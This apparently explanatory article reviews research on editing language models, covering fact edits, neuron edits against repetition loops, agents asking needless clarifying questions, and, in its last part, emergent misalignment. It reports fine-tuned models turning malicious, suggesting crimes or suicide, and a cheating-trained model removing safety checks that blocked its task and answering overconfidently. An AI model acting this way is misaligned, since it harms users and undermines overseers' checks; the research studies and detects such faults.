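Suppose 70% of school A's graduates are producers and 10% are politicians, while for school B the figures are 10% and 60%. If someone has a 90% chance of having attended A and a 10% chance of having attended B, the probability that they are a producer is 0.64 and the probability that they are a politician is 0.15. If strong new evidence raises the chance of B to 95%, these probabilities become 0.13 and about 0.58. The most likely occupation changes from producer to politician, even though the new evidence was only about the school.

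In one test, the researchers edited a language model to say that Grace Stone Coates had studied at San Salvador University. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but did not change the occupation.

When an edit should have changed a dependent answer, the model gave the edited fact correctly 100% of the time, but its agreement with the Bayesian reasoner on the dependent fact fell from 97% to 1%. Answers about other people hardly changed, so these edits would have looked excellent on the usual tests.

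The edited model also failed to conclude that the sentence it had just learned "is true". This failure is weaker evidence of a problem with editing, because the model had apparently never learned what words like "true" and "not" meant. Hase and colleagues tested one editing method, a restricted form of fine-tuning, and acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

### Why damage accumulates

In the earlier 2×2 example, changing the weights to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also narrowed the margin by which the model placed the Louvre in Paris. The next edit starts from these altered weights and may eliminate the rest of that margin. It may also disturb the edit to the tower's location.

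Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, give a further reason why small edits can have large effects. A layer's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Ren and colleagues compare the change that an edit makes in each direction with the usual size of the activations there:

relative change = |c| / (σ / √n)

Here c is the change in that direction, σ is the direction's singular value, which measures how large the activations are along it, and n is the number of inputs sampled. A change of 0.1 hardly matters where activations are usually about 10, but it is ten times the usual signal where they are about 0.01. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the usual signal in the strongest direction was more than 100 million times that in the weakest.

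After 1,000 edits with MEMIT, the largest relative changes in that layer were in weak directions. Ren and colleagues do not assume that these directions carry important information, and they show only a correlation between the distortion and lost abilities.

### Keeping an update away from stored facts

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent the damage by restricting where an update can go. As in ROME, a table of weights W turns keys into values. Let the matrix K₀ hold the keys of the facts to preserve. If an update Δ′ satisfies Δ′K₀ = 0, then

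(W + Δ′)K₀ = WK₀

and every preserved key still returns its old value, however large the update is.

To find such updates, AlphaEdit takes K₀K₀ᵀ, the matrix called C in ROME and again estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, and finds its eigenvectors, the independent directions in which those keys lie. It keeps only the eigenvectors that the keys hardly use, those with eigenvalues below 0.01, and puts them in a matrix Û. The projection is

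P = ÛÛᵀ

Multiplying any update Δ by P removes the part that would affect the preserved keys. AlphaEdit then chooses Δ to make the following total as small as possible:

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term fits the new keys K₁ to their new values V₁, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects the keys Kₚ of earlier edits. The best update has an exact formula:

ΔP = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

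This method could not change anything in the 2×2 example, because the keys of the Louvre and the Colosseum already use both directions. Suppose the keys have three numbers: (1, 0, 0) for the Louvre, (0, 1, 0) for the Colosseum and (1, 0.5, 1) for the Eiffel Tower. W has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the tower's value is (1, 0.5), which means Paris. Only the third direction is free, so the edit changes only the third number in each row. The new rows, (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0.5), give the tower the value (0, 1), which means Rome, and leave the values of the other two landmarks unchanged. The term that keeps the change small would stop the edit halfway, at (0.5, 0.75), which still favours Rome.

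Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, 100 at a time. As before, the scores only compare the probabilities of the old and new answers.

| Method | Edited statement | Rephrasings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did much better than the others, and the model kept its scores on general language tasks after 3,000 edits. However, the model's score for similar subjects still fell by more than 20 points. One likely reason is that the guarantee covers only the sampled keys, so a landmark outside the sample can have a key with a component in the "free" directions.

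Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores after 2,000 edits. By 5,000 edits, success on the edited statements had fallen to 48–50% in all four models they tested, about the same as choosing randomly between the two answers. They suggest that the free directions may have filled up. But by 10,000 edits GPT-J was back at 97.8%, which this explanation does not predict, and they could not tell whether the recovery was real. Llama 3 8B lost much of its general ability, with its score on BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions, falling from above 0.8 to below 0.1.

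The method's success also depended on the model's design. On Qwen2.5 3B, 99.8% of edits succeeded, but fewer than 50% did on either Phi-3 or Gemma 2. Gemma 2 has an extra step that rescales the block's output after the edited weights, which may break the assumption that the update passes through unchanged. The Phi-3 result is less informative because the test barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones even before editing.

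### When the model writes its own answer

Suresh and Hariharan also found that edited models often produced incoherent text while scoring well on probability-based tests. They could not rule out a fault in the published code as the cause, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a large gap between editing scores and the answers that models write.

In one study, researchers collected 19,249 ordinary questions, tried six editing methods on the ones a model answered wrongly, and then let the model answer normally. On Llama 2 7B, the methods corrected 38.5% of the errors on average, whereas editing papers had typically reported about 96%.

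Scores fell similarly on older, easier benchmarks, so the new questions were not the main cause. Yang and colleagues found that two features of the usual tests inflated the scores. Under teacher forcing, the model receives the correct preceding words before it predicts each next word of the answer, so an early mistake cannot lead to others. The tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, so later errors don't count. When asked about April Fools' Day, one edited model correctly began "April 1st", then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

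Changing only how the answer was cut off made a large difference. With ROME on Llama 3 8B, 95.4% of answers were right when the test stopped the model at the correct length, but only 47.8% were right when the model decided where to stop. For one form of fine-tuning, the same change lowered the score from 100% to 20.2%.

Sequences of edits did far worse, with average success of about 9% after 1,000 edits made one at a time. ROME and MEMIT were at or near zero, while that form of fine-tuning still reached 40.5%. Making all 1,000 edits in a single batch helped MEMIT, but its success stayed below 30%. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit.

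Keeping new facts outside the weights avoids much of this damage. Ren and colleagues compared weight editing with a simple retrieval system, which stores new facts as text and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Retrieval outperformed every weight-editing method they tested, across different kinds of knowledge and numbers of edits. This agrees with the RippleEdits result from three years earlier.

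### A memory that the network reads again

One explanation for poor ripple effects is that correcting a fact changes other answers only if the network looks that fact up again when working them out. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, tested this in small networks trained on an artificial set of about 40,000 facts. Some questions needed one fact and others needed two in succession, like the question about the head of state of Lena's country.

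Niu built four kinds of network. The first was an ordinary 12-layer transformer, and the second used the same three layers four times in a loop. The third and fourth were these same two designs with a shared memory added, which the network read three times while answering. The memory had 128 components, and each fact was stored mainly in one of them.

Niu then changed the first fact in a two-step question. The table includes only edits that worked and questions that the network had answered correctly before the edit. Each range covers five training runs.

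| Network | Two-step answers that followed the edit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0–3% |
| Looped | 4–30% |
| Ordinary with memory | 71–96% |
| Looped with memory | 78–92% |

The loop made little difference once a network had the memory. In the looped network with memory, each fact tested came from the same component whether the question asked for it directly or needed it as a second step, so editing that component affected both kinds of question.

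A simpler explanation for part of the ordinary network's low score is that it may have stored the two-step answers from its training data separately, like saved conclusions in a rule base. It had learned those answers but could not combine facts in new ways. Separate storage cannot be the whole explanation, because the looped network did learn to combine facts in new ways and most edits to it still failed to spread.

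Edits to the looped network with memory changed between 0.1% and 1.5% of unrelated facts. Facts in the same component as the edited one changed more often, from about 5% of those with the least similar activations to as many as 50% of those with more similar ones. When Niu reduced the memory to 13 components, the share of two-step answers that followed the edit fell only from 86% to 78%, so the benefit did not depend on giving each fact almost its own component.

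Niu edited the memory in two of the networks and ordinary MLP weights in the others. Niu did not search the looped network thoroughly for a better place to edit. The study covers only artificial facts and two-step questions, and Niu does not claim the result extends to language models trained on ordinary text or to retrieval systems.

### Writing a fact so that the next step can use it

Language models trained on ordinary text have no separate memory of this kind, but they may fail for a related reason. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, small compared with the leading ones. After fine-tuning on a person's new citizenship, the models could state it 97% to 100% of the time. They were right only about 30% of the time when asked to name the head of state of that person's country without writing out intermediate steps. In 25%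 to 56% of the errors, the model named the new country instead of its head of state.

To answer such a question, the model must first turn "the country she is a citizen of" into a representation of Japan, then find Japan's head of state. Shi found that the second step starts using this representation in the early to middle layers. Fine-tuning had taught the model to output the word "Japan", but in most cases the activations for the phrase still resembled the old country's more than the new one's.

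Shi tested this by replacing those activations with the ones the original model produces when given the new country's name. This change alone raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to about 54%, so the knowledge needed for the second step was still in the model.

Shi's editing method, LEGIBLE, builds this replacement into training. Alongside the usual training on the new fact, it minimises

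‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

where h is the list of activations for a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Lena", and e is the list that the original model produces for "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". Another term holds the same phrase steady for a few other people. The table shows accuracy on 213 two-step questions. CaKE is an earlier method that adds practice questions written by another language model.

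| Model | Original facts, no edit | Fine-tuning | CaKE | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 54% | 30% | 27% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 30% | 34% | 62% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52% | 30% | 31% | 63% |

With LEGIBLE, the models combined edited facts more reliably than facts learned in their original training. CaKE's practice questions helped little, which supports Shi's view that the models did not need more training in reasoning.

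The best place to teach a fact may therefore differ from the place where later steps need it. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on new facts by adding small sets of trainable weights to different layers. When they added weights to only one region, the later layers worked best. Adding weights to all layers worked better still, with 89.6% accuracy on direct and rephrased questions and 82.0% on questions that used the facts in new ways.

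LEGIBLE still had side effects. After an edit, Qwen2.5 7B kept 92% of its correct answers about unrelated facts, but only 66% of those about the same relation for other people. After ordinary fine-tuning, it kept 42% of the latter. Shi also gave each edit its own added weights on a fresh copy of the model, so these results do not show whether thousands of such edits could share one model.

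## Stopping a language model from repeating itself by changing a few neurons

When a language model gets stuck repeating itself, there is no single answer to replace, as there is in a fact edit, because the error builds up over hundreds of tokens. In *Can Editing 1 Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons behind such loops in four of Google's Gemma 4 models and tried to stop the loops by changing those neurons' weights.

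The models looped when asked for a long list of facts, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of the television series *Firefly*. On the worst prompts, 7 out of 8 responses ended in a loop. A repetition penalty, a setting that makes a model less likely to reuse a token, can prevent loops, but correct text also contains repeated tokens. With a strong penalty, one model spoiled at least 20 of 30 long computer programs, for example by writing "writable!" instead of the real command "writeln!".

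### Two kinds of loop

In a tight loop, the model repeats the same short phrase until it reaches its length limit. In a soft loop, it keeps numbering the list but repeats the same entry. When asked to list the constellations, the smallest model began properly, then wrote "Volans" for 41 of the 88 entries.

Lazaridis and colleagues wrote a program to detect both kinds. It looks for a sequence of 5 to 40 tokens that repeats exactly, and for list entries that are identical apart from their numbers. To test the program, people labelled 81 responses without seeing its output. It had flagged 41 of them, and people labelled 36 of those repetitive (a precision of 87.8%). It missed 8 of the 44 responses that people labelled repetitive (a recall of 81.8%). Those eight contained long repeated blocks, so an edit that only lengthened the repeated passage could appear to stop the repetition.

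### From a loop to a layer to a neuron

The researchers began their search for a cause with one recorded loop per model. They set the output of a single attention or MLP block to zero and measured how much the probability of the loop's next token changed. They repeated this ablation for every layer, which left them with a few candidate layers.

Within a candidate layer, they ranked the neurons by gradient times activation:

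Δₙ = −Σₚ aₙ(p) · gₙ(p)

Here aₙ(p) is the activation of neuron n at position p in the text, and gₙ(p) is the derivative of the loop token's log-probability with respect to that activation. The score estimates how much turning the neuron off would change the log-probability. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 at one position, and an activation of 1 and a gradient of −0.1 at another. Its score is −(0.6 − 0.1) = −0.5, so it promotes the loop. A neuron with a positive score suppresses the loop.

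One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every neuron in the layer, whereas switching the neurons off individually would take a separate pass for each. But the score assumes that the log-probability changes linearly with a neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and adds the square of that activation to the log-probability. The gradient is then 4 and the score is −8, but switching the neuron off lowers the log-probability by only 4.

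Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that this kind of error comes mainly from the layers after the neuron, not from the neuron's own activation function. They correct the estimate by adding half the second derivative times the square of the change in activation. In the example, the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, and adding it to the estimate gives the right answer of −4. *AtP* (2024) describes another problem, which arises when a component affects the output both directly and through later components. If these effects have opposite signs, they can cancel in the gradient and make an important component look unimportant.

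Lazaridis and colleagues therefore used the ranking only to propose candidate neurons, which they tested on whole responses. They removed a neuron's contribution to later layers, strengthened it, weakened it or reversed its sign. Each edited model answered eight prompts, eight times each with its reasoning written out first and eight times each without, for 128 responses.

### How many neurons it took

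| Model | Selected edit | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Reverse one neuron and strengthen another | 13 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| E4B | Remove 3 neurons | 14 of 128 | 2 of 128 |
| 26B | Remove 3 experts | 10 of 128 | 3 of 128 |
| 31B | Remove 1,062 neurons | 14 of 128 | 1 of 128 |

In E2B, the smallest model, removing the three neurons that most promoted the loop still left four loops, in which the model got stuck on other constellations. Other neurons could evidently sustain the same fault. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found a similar limit in earlier models. Its tests of switching off the neurons it identified suggested that they caused only about 30% of the repetition.

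Reversing a single neuron in E2B worked better than removing three, because it pushed the model away from the loop. This change eliminated all 13 loops but lowered the model's score on a test of following instructions by 2.6 percentage points. Reversing the neuron slightly less strongly and tripling the output of a second one reduced the largest loss on any valid benchmark to 0.74 points.

The 31B model needed a larger edit partly because different prompts led to different loops. It tended to get stuck on "The Message" when listing episodes of *Firefly* and on "The Detail" when listing those of *The Wire*. Removing only the neurons that ranked highly for both prompts left at least 9 of the 13 loops that occurred when the model wrote out its reasoning. The researchers instead combined the top 1,000 neurons for *Firefly* with the top 100 for *The Wire*, for a total of 1,062 because 38 were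 on both lists.

The 26B model is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 128 small networks, called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each token. The researchers compared how often the router selected each expert before and during a loop. Three experts were selected for under 6% of tokens before the loop and over 60% during it, and removing those three gave the best result. Removing more did not help, because the model still looped in other ways.

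### New prompts and random neurons

The researchers had chosen these edits by their results on the same prompts, so they ran a held-out test without changing the edits further. It used reworded versions of four prompts, two new lists and new random seeds. Loops fell from 46 to 12 out of 384 responses. All 46 came from the reworded prompts, since the new lists caused no loops even before editing. The test therefore shows that the edits reduce loops for new wordings, but not that they do so for other subjects.

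The single-neuron edit did much worse here than in development. It reduced E2B's loops only from six to four out of 96, fixing five but causing three new ones. Editing two neurons left one loop, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

As with edits to facts, an edit's success is only weak evidence that the researchers found the right place. So they also made five random edits to each model, using the same layers, type of change and number of neurons or experts as the chosen edit. The table gives the percentage of held-out responses that looped, with 48 responses per edit in each row.

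| Model | Reasoning written out | No edit | Chosen edit | Average random edit | Random edits at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Yes | 0% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 4 of 5 |
| E2B | No | 12.5% | 0% | 8.3% | 0 of 5 |
| E4B | Yes | 18.8% | 4.2% | 13.3% | 0 of 5 |
| E4B | No | 18.8% | 0% | 17.1% | 0 of 5 |
| 26B | Yes | 10.4% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 2 of 5 |
| 26B | No | 8.3% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 4 of 5 |
| 31B | Yes | 27.1% | 6.3% | 17.5% | 0 of 5 |
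| 31B | No | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 4 of 5 |

The chosen neurons in E4B clearly mattered. In the 26B model, random experts did about as well as the three chosen ones, so there is little evidence that those three mattered more than others. Random edits also reduced loops somewhat in the 31B model, so part of the benefit there may come from disturbing that layer in any way.

Even this control may favour the chosen neurons, because the researchers searched for the layer, number and type of change that worked best for those neurons, then applied the same settings to the random ones. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, random locations often did as well as the chosen ones, but only after the edit had been optimised for each location.

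Comparing against random components can change the conclusion for ordinary training too. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned only the 800 components of a model that seemed most important for arithmetic. This worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 random components. They argue that training moves a skill to new components, which they had frozen because they were not yet important.

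### What the benchmarks missed

On three other benchmarks, which were not used to choose the edits, scores changed by −3.4 to +4.0 percentage points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but with 500 questions per test, a loss of several points could have gone unnoticed.

The edit had a larger side effect on the lists themselves. Before the edit, E2B never looped when it wrote out its reasoning, and it finished 44 of 48 held-out responses. After the edit, it finished 33, and its lists had 13 fewer distinct entries on average.

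### The strongest signal was in the wrong layer

In one of E2B's recorded loops, the model was about to write "Scorpius" again and gave the word's first token a probability of 0.99997. Switching off the MLP block in layer 13 reduced this to 0.017. Switching off attention in layer 14 or the MLP block in layer 15 reduced it almost to zero, and no other layer mattered. But when the researchers removed neurons in layer 15, the model kept repeating a different constellation. They tried every layer from 8 to 20, and only edits in layer 10 reliably stopped the loops without lowering benchmark scores.

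Lazaridis and colleagues eventually reversed a neuron in layer 10, but switching it off at the point where the model repeated "Scorpius" changed the word's probability by less than 0.0001. They think its small effect accumulates over hundreds of tokens and gradually steers the list towards one name. On this account, layers 13 to 15 produce the repeated word, but the loop is best prevented in an earlier layer. Hase and colleagues had similarly found that the layers where tracing locates a fact are not necessarily the best ones to edit.

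For E4B and the 31B model, ablation had originally identified the layer that the researchers then edited. They later repeated the ablation on six recorded loops from each model, and the edited layer was never the one that most strongly supported the loop.

The neuron rankings also varied widely between loops from the same prompt. Their average rank correlation was 0.056 for E4B and 0.122 for the 31B model, where 0 means no relation. Even the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10% and 20%, respectively. That is more than the 1% or less expected by chance, so the rankings contain some information, but a different recording of the same fault would have produced a mostly different list of top neurons. The evidence for E4B's three neurons therefore comes from the tests on whole responses and the random controls, not from their rank.

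### A loop caused by a missing fact

The two larger models also failed in a way that the edits could not repair. When they had more room to reason, they would propose an episode title, reject it, and propose it again, sometimes for thousands of tokens. Lazaridis and colleagues call this doom looping, and argue that it happens because the model has not learned the correct title. Changing a few neurons can't supply that title, though it can stop the model from repeating a wrong one.

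They gave both models up to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens to answer the three most troublesome prompts. In the 31B model, the edit reduced the number of responses with tight loops from 24 to 10 out of 48, but the number in which the model was still correcting itself at the token limit rose from 6 to 26. The table shows how many responses ended normally.

| Change | 26B | 31B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 48 | 16 of 48 |
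| Edit | 9 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| Mild repetition penalty | 29 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Edit and penalty | 32 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

The edit also removed some useful repetition. Before listing the constellations, the unedited 31B model often checked its work by going through the alphabet, noting "none" for W, X, Y and Z. With the 4,000-token limit, it produced a complete list in five of eight attempts. After the edit, it did so only once, and in the other attempts it skipped the check and then began doom looping.

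Training can also remove loops. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* describes a method that finds the token where a loop begins and trains the model to prefer alternatives at that point. On an early version of one of the company's models, the method reduced the rate of loops on hard mathematics and coding prompts from 10.2% to 1.4%.

Lazaridis and colleagues compared this training method with neuron editing on Qwen3.5-4B, using 400 new prompts and Liquid AI's loop detector. The original model looped 181 times, a version with 100 reversed neurons looped 104 times, and the trained version never looped. However, after training, only 68 of the 181 responses that had looped ended normally, and 113 ran to the length limit. On Gemma's E4B, the same training left the number of loops at 18 of 96, whereas removing three neurons had reduced it to two.

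### Agents that ask unnecessary questions

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) makes a broader comparison between localised edits and training, using language-model agents that ask for clarification when a request is already clear. In each test, an agent sees three items and a short request, such as one to send the draft addressed to Sam, and must either act or ask one question. When only one item fitted the request, four of the five models asked a question in 84% to 90% of cases, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so in 36%.

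Despite the paper's title, the labels came from a program that knew the right item and imitated a human supervisor. Two people who judged samples of its decisions agreed with it closely. The researchers considered 13 model families but could use only these five, because they needed models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests.

They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's activations just before it replied, whether it would ask. The classifier gave them a direction d in those activations. To test whether this direction affected the decision, they changed only the part of the activations h that lay along it:

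h′ = h + (t − h·d) d

Suppose h·d averages 4 when the model asks and 1 when it acts. The mild version of the test sets t to 1, and the strong version sets it to −2, twice as far from 4. In held-out tests, the strong version turned 72% to 100% of unnecessary questions into actions. The researchers tried random directions only in the mild version, and these changed at most one case in 74. In the same version, the chosen direction changed 12% to 20% of cases in four models and 75% in Phi-4.

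A second classifier showed that in every model except Phi-4, the activations represented the request as clear even when the model asked about it. Changing this representation had almost no effect on the decision in the two models where the researchers tried it, so teaching these models to recognise ambiguity better would have been the wrong repair.

### No cheap way to predict which repair will work

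Zavattari and colleagues then tried to make the correction permanent by training a small set of added weights. The localised version put these weights only in the layers around the one they had identified. The other version, imitation training, used the same corrections but added weights to every layer. To pass, a model had to cut both the number of interventions it needed and a measure of the supervisor's workload by at least half, keep nearly all its useful questions and lose little general ability.

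| Model | Localised edit: runs passed | Imitation training: runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Imitation training made Qwen drop too many useful questions and start repeating questions the user had already answered. The localised edit stopped Gemma from asking any questions, even when the request was ambiguous.

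After seeing the results for Qwen and gemma, the researchers looked for a measurement that would predict which repair would work. The direction for asking overlapped with one for the style of the reply, with a cosine of 0.52 in gemma and 0.12 in Qwen (1 means identical directions). They therefore predicted that localised edits would work where the overlap was small. OLMo had the smallest overlap, 0.07, but its localised edit failed and imitation training succeeded.

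The researchers next suspected that the edit had failed in OLMo because the direction took effect too early, about halfway through the network. This second rule predicted that a localised edit to Phi-4 would remove too many useful questions, while the first rule predicted that the edit would pass every test. The researchers wrote down both predictions in advance. In the first run, Phi-4 kept enough of its useful questions, but the supervisor's workload fell by only 28%, so both predictions were wrong. The researchers chose not to fit a third rule to the same five models.

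The project had begun with a different fault, which came from the program that ran the agents rather than from the models' weights. In 45% to 67% of episodes, agents asked a question, received the answer and then asked again, because the program had left their earlier question out of the prompt. Once the researchers included it, the fault disappeared in both models they tested.

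## Tracing broadly harmful behaviour to a direction inside the model

Some faults are dispositions that appear in conversations with little in common. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

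In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause. They first reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions per field, each with one correct, one obviously wrong and one subtly wrong answer. Training on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

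The researchers measured misalignment with 44 prompts and used a language model to grade the answers. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

The bad answers came from a language model that had been told to give wrong answers, so the fine-tuned model might have copied malice in the text. The researchers therefore also used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. When the scores rewarded wrong answers, OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned too. A score carries very little information, which suggests training had strengthened something the model already contained.

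### Splitting activations into features

To find out what that was, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a list of activations h as a sum of a few fixed directions:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction, each z is the strength of that direction in this list, and b is a constant baseline. Training adjusts the directions to make the two sides as close as possible, while allowing only a few strengths to be nonzero. Researchers call the directions features because they hope each one stands for a recognisable concept.

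The limit on how many directions can be active affects which ones the autoencoder uses. Suppose the activations are (3, 4), the baseline is zero and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations equal 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. If only one direction can be active, the autoencoder must use the third. This is the better description if a single concept produced both numbers.

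OpenAI's autoencoder had 2.1 million features, of which at most 64 could be active for any token. OpenAI trained it on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version, using about 136 billion tokens of text similar to the model's own training data. The features had no labels, so people, with help from a language model, interpreted them afterwards by reading the passages that activated each one most.

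### From 2.1 million features to ten

The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts and calculated how much each feature's average activation had risen. They averaged these increases over nine misaligned models, ranked the features and kept about 1,000 candidates.

A feature could become more active without affecting the model's behaviour, so they tested the candidates by steering. This means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations of every token in the layer:

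h′ = h + s · d

A positive s strengthens the feature and a negative s weakens it. If the feature contributes to misalignment, strengthening it should make the original model misaligned, and weakening it should make a misaligned model behave better. Steering too strongly in any direction can turn a model's output into nonsense, so the researchers limited the strength for each feature to keep incoherent answers at 10% or less. They then selected the ten features that most strongly produced misalignment in the original model. Weakening these features also suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

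The table shows five of the ten.

| Rank by increase in activation | Researchers' label | Typical text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic persona | Quotations from morally questionable characters |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire | Reports of sarcastic remarks |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters |
| 89 | Sarcastic advice | Long passages of deliberately bad advice |
| 249 | Understatement | Stories that play down something important |

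The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect on misalignment, although the activations of nine other features had increased more. Another of the ten features with the strongest effects ranked only 573rd by increase in activation. Comparing activations narrowed the search, but steering tests were needed to identify which features affected misalignment.

The increase in the toxic persona feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main experiments. This was not a fully held-out test, because the researchers had chosen the feature using misaligned models of the same kind.

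### Why bad car advice might lead to crime

Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona feature made it answer like a comically evil character. The feature was also active on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions, especially jailbreaks that told the model to play a character.

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character reduces the error on the fine-tuning examples because it makes bad car advice more likely, but the same character also recommends crimes. Like deleting "small in width" from the cup rules, this change fits the examples but also affects cases they do not include.

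The reasoning o3-mini wrote before answering fits this account. Models rewarded for wrong answers referred to characters such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" much more often than models rewarded for correct answers.

However, the toxic persona cannot be the whole cause. Steering with it produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm and satire feature did increase factual errors. The fine-tuned models also differed: those trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful suggestions. None of them showed the same mixture of behaviours that steering with any single feature produced.

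### A repair that did not need the location

The researchers had located the fault in the model's activations, but they repaired it with ordinary training. They took the model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, all from one ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, with 0.5% of answers misaligned after the same number of steps.

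This procedure did not use the toxic persona feature. Subtracting the feature also suppressed misalignment, but someone would have to subtract it every time the model ran.

At the end of the further training, the model trained on good health advice was still more likely to show the original fault, writing insecure code, than the one trained on secure code. Training on an unrelated subject may therefore have stopped the bad behaviour from spreading without fully removing its source. On a broader set of tests, some harmful behaviours had not returned to their original levels even after 180 steps.

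Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always reduce misalignment. A version of GPT-4o trained to answer every request gave misaligned answers 7% of the time in testing. About half of those answers suggested suicide to people who had asked about an ordinary problem. Fine-tuning this version on harmless answers written by people made it more misaligned.

### Detecting the fault before it shows

Knowing which feature to watch may help more with detecting misalignment than with repairing it. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

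The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating, such as skipping the tests that check whether a program works. This model scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts. But it was more likely than a comparison model to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. The feature's increased activity was therefore a sign of a problem that the main test had missed.

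The warning did not work for every kind of data. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on flawed code and wrong answers written by people, it sometimes gave misaligned answers, but the toxic persona feature stayed almost inactive. Good human-written data had nearly the same effect as bad data, and the misalignment almost disappeared once the researchers excluded models that often wrote incoherent text. They think this misalignment was a different fault. The evidence therefore supports the persona account well for the artificial data sets, but not for every model that becomes harmful after training.

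It was also an unusually easy case, because the researchers already knew what behaviour to look for, could reproduce it with 44 prompts, and had a copy of the model from just before a short period of training. When they ranked features using the fine-tuning data instead of those prompts, the toxic persona and the three main sarcasm features were still among the top 100. They did not show that this would work for a fault nobody had noticed.

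### Evidence from other models

Wang and colleagues describe the results of two related 2025 papers on the same fault. In one, Turner and colleagues produced the fault by training a very small set of added weights, in some cases attached to just one of a model's weight tables. One of their models, with 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. A small change in the weights can therefore cause a fault that affects many kinds of conversation.

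Soligo and colleagues, working with a similar model, found a direction for misalignment without a sparse autoencoder, by subtracting the average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned ones. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models behave better. This supports the idea that one direction can control much of the behaviour, although they also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment. It does not establish that the direction represents a character.

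Different teams using sparse autoencoders obtained different features from the same model, according to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a guide to methods for studying the inside of language models. Some features also proved vaguer than their labels. One labelled "God" could respond to any text that expressed awe, or to text with no clear connection to religion. The explanation in terms of characters depends on the labels being right, but the steering results do not, since they show what a direction does whatever people call it.

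### How two neurons can hold five concepts

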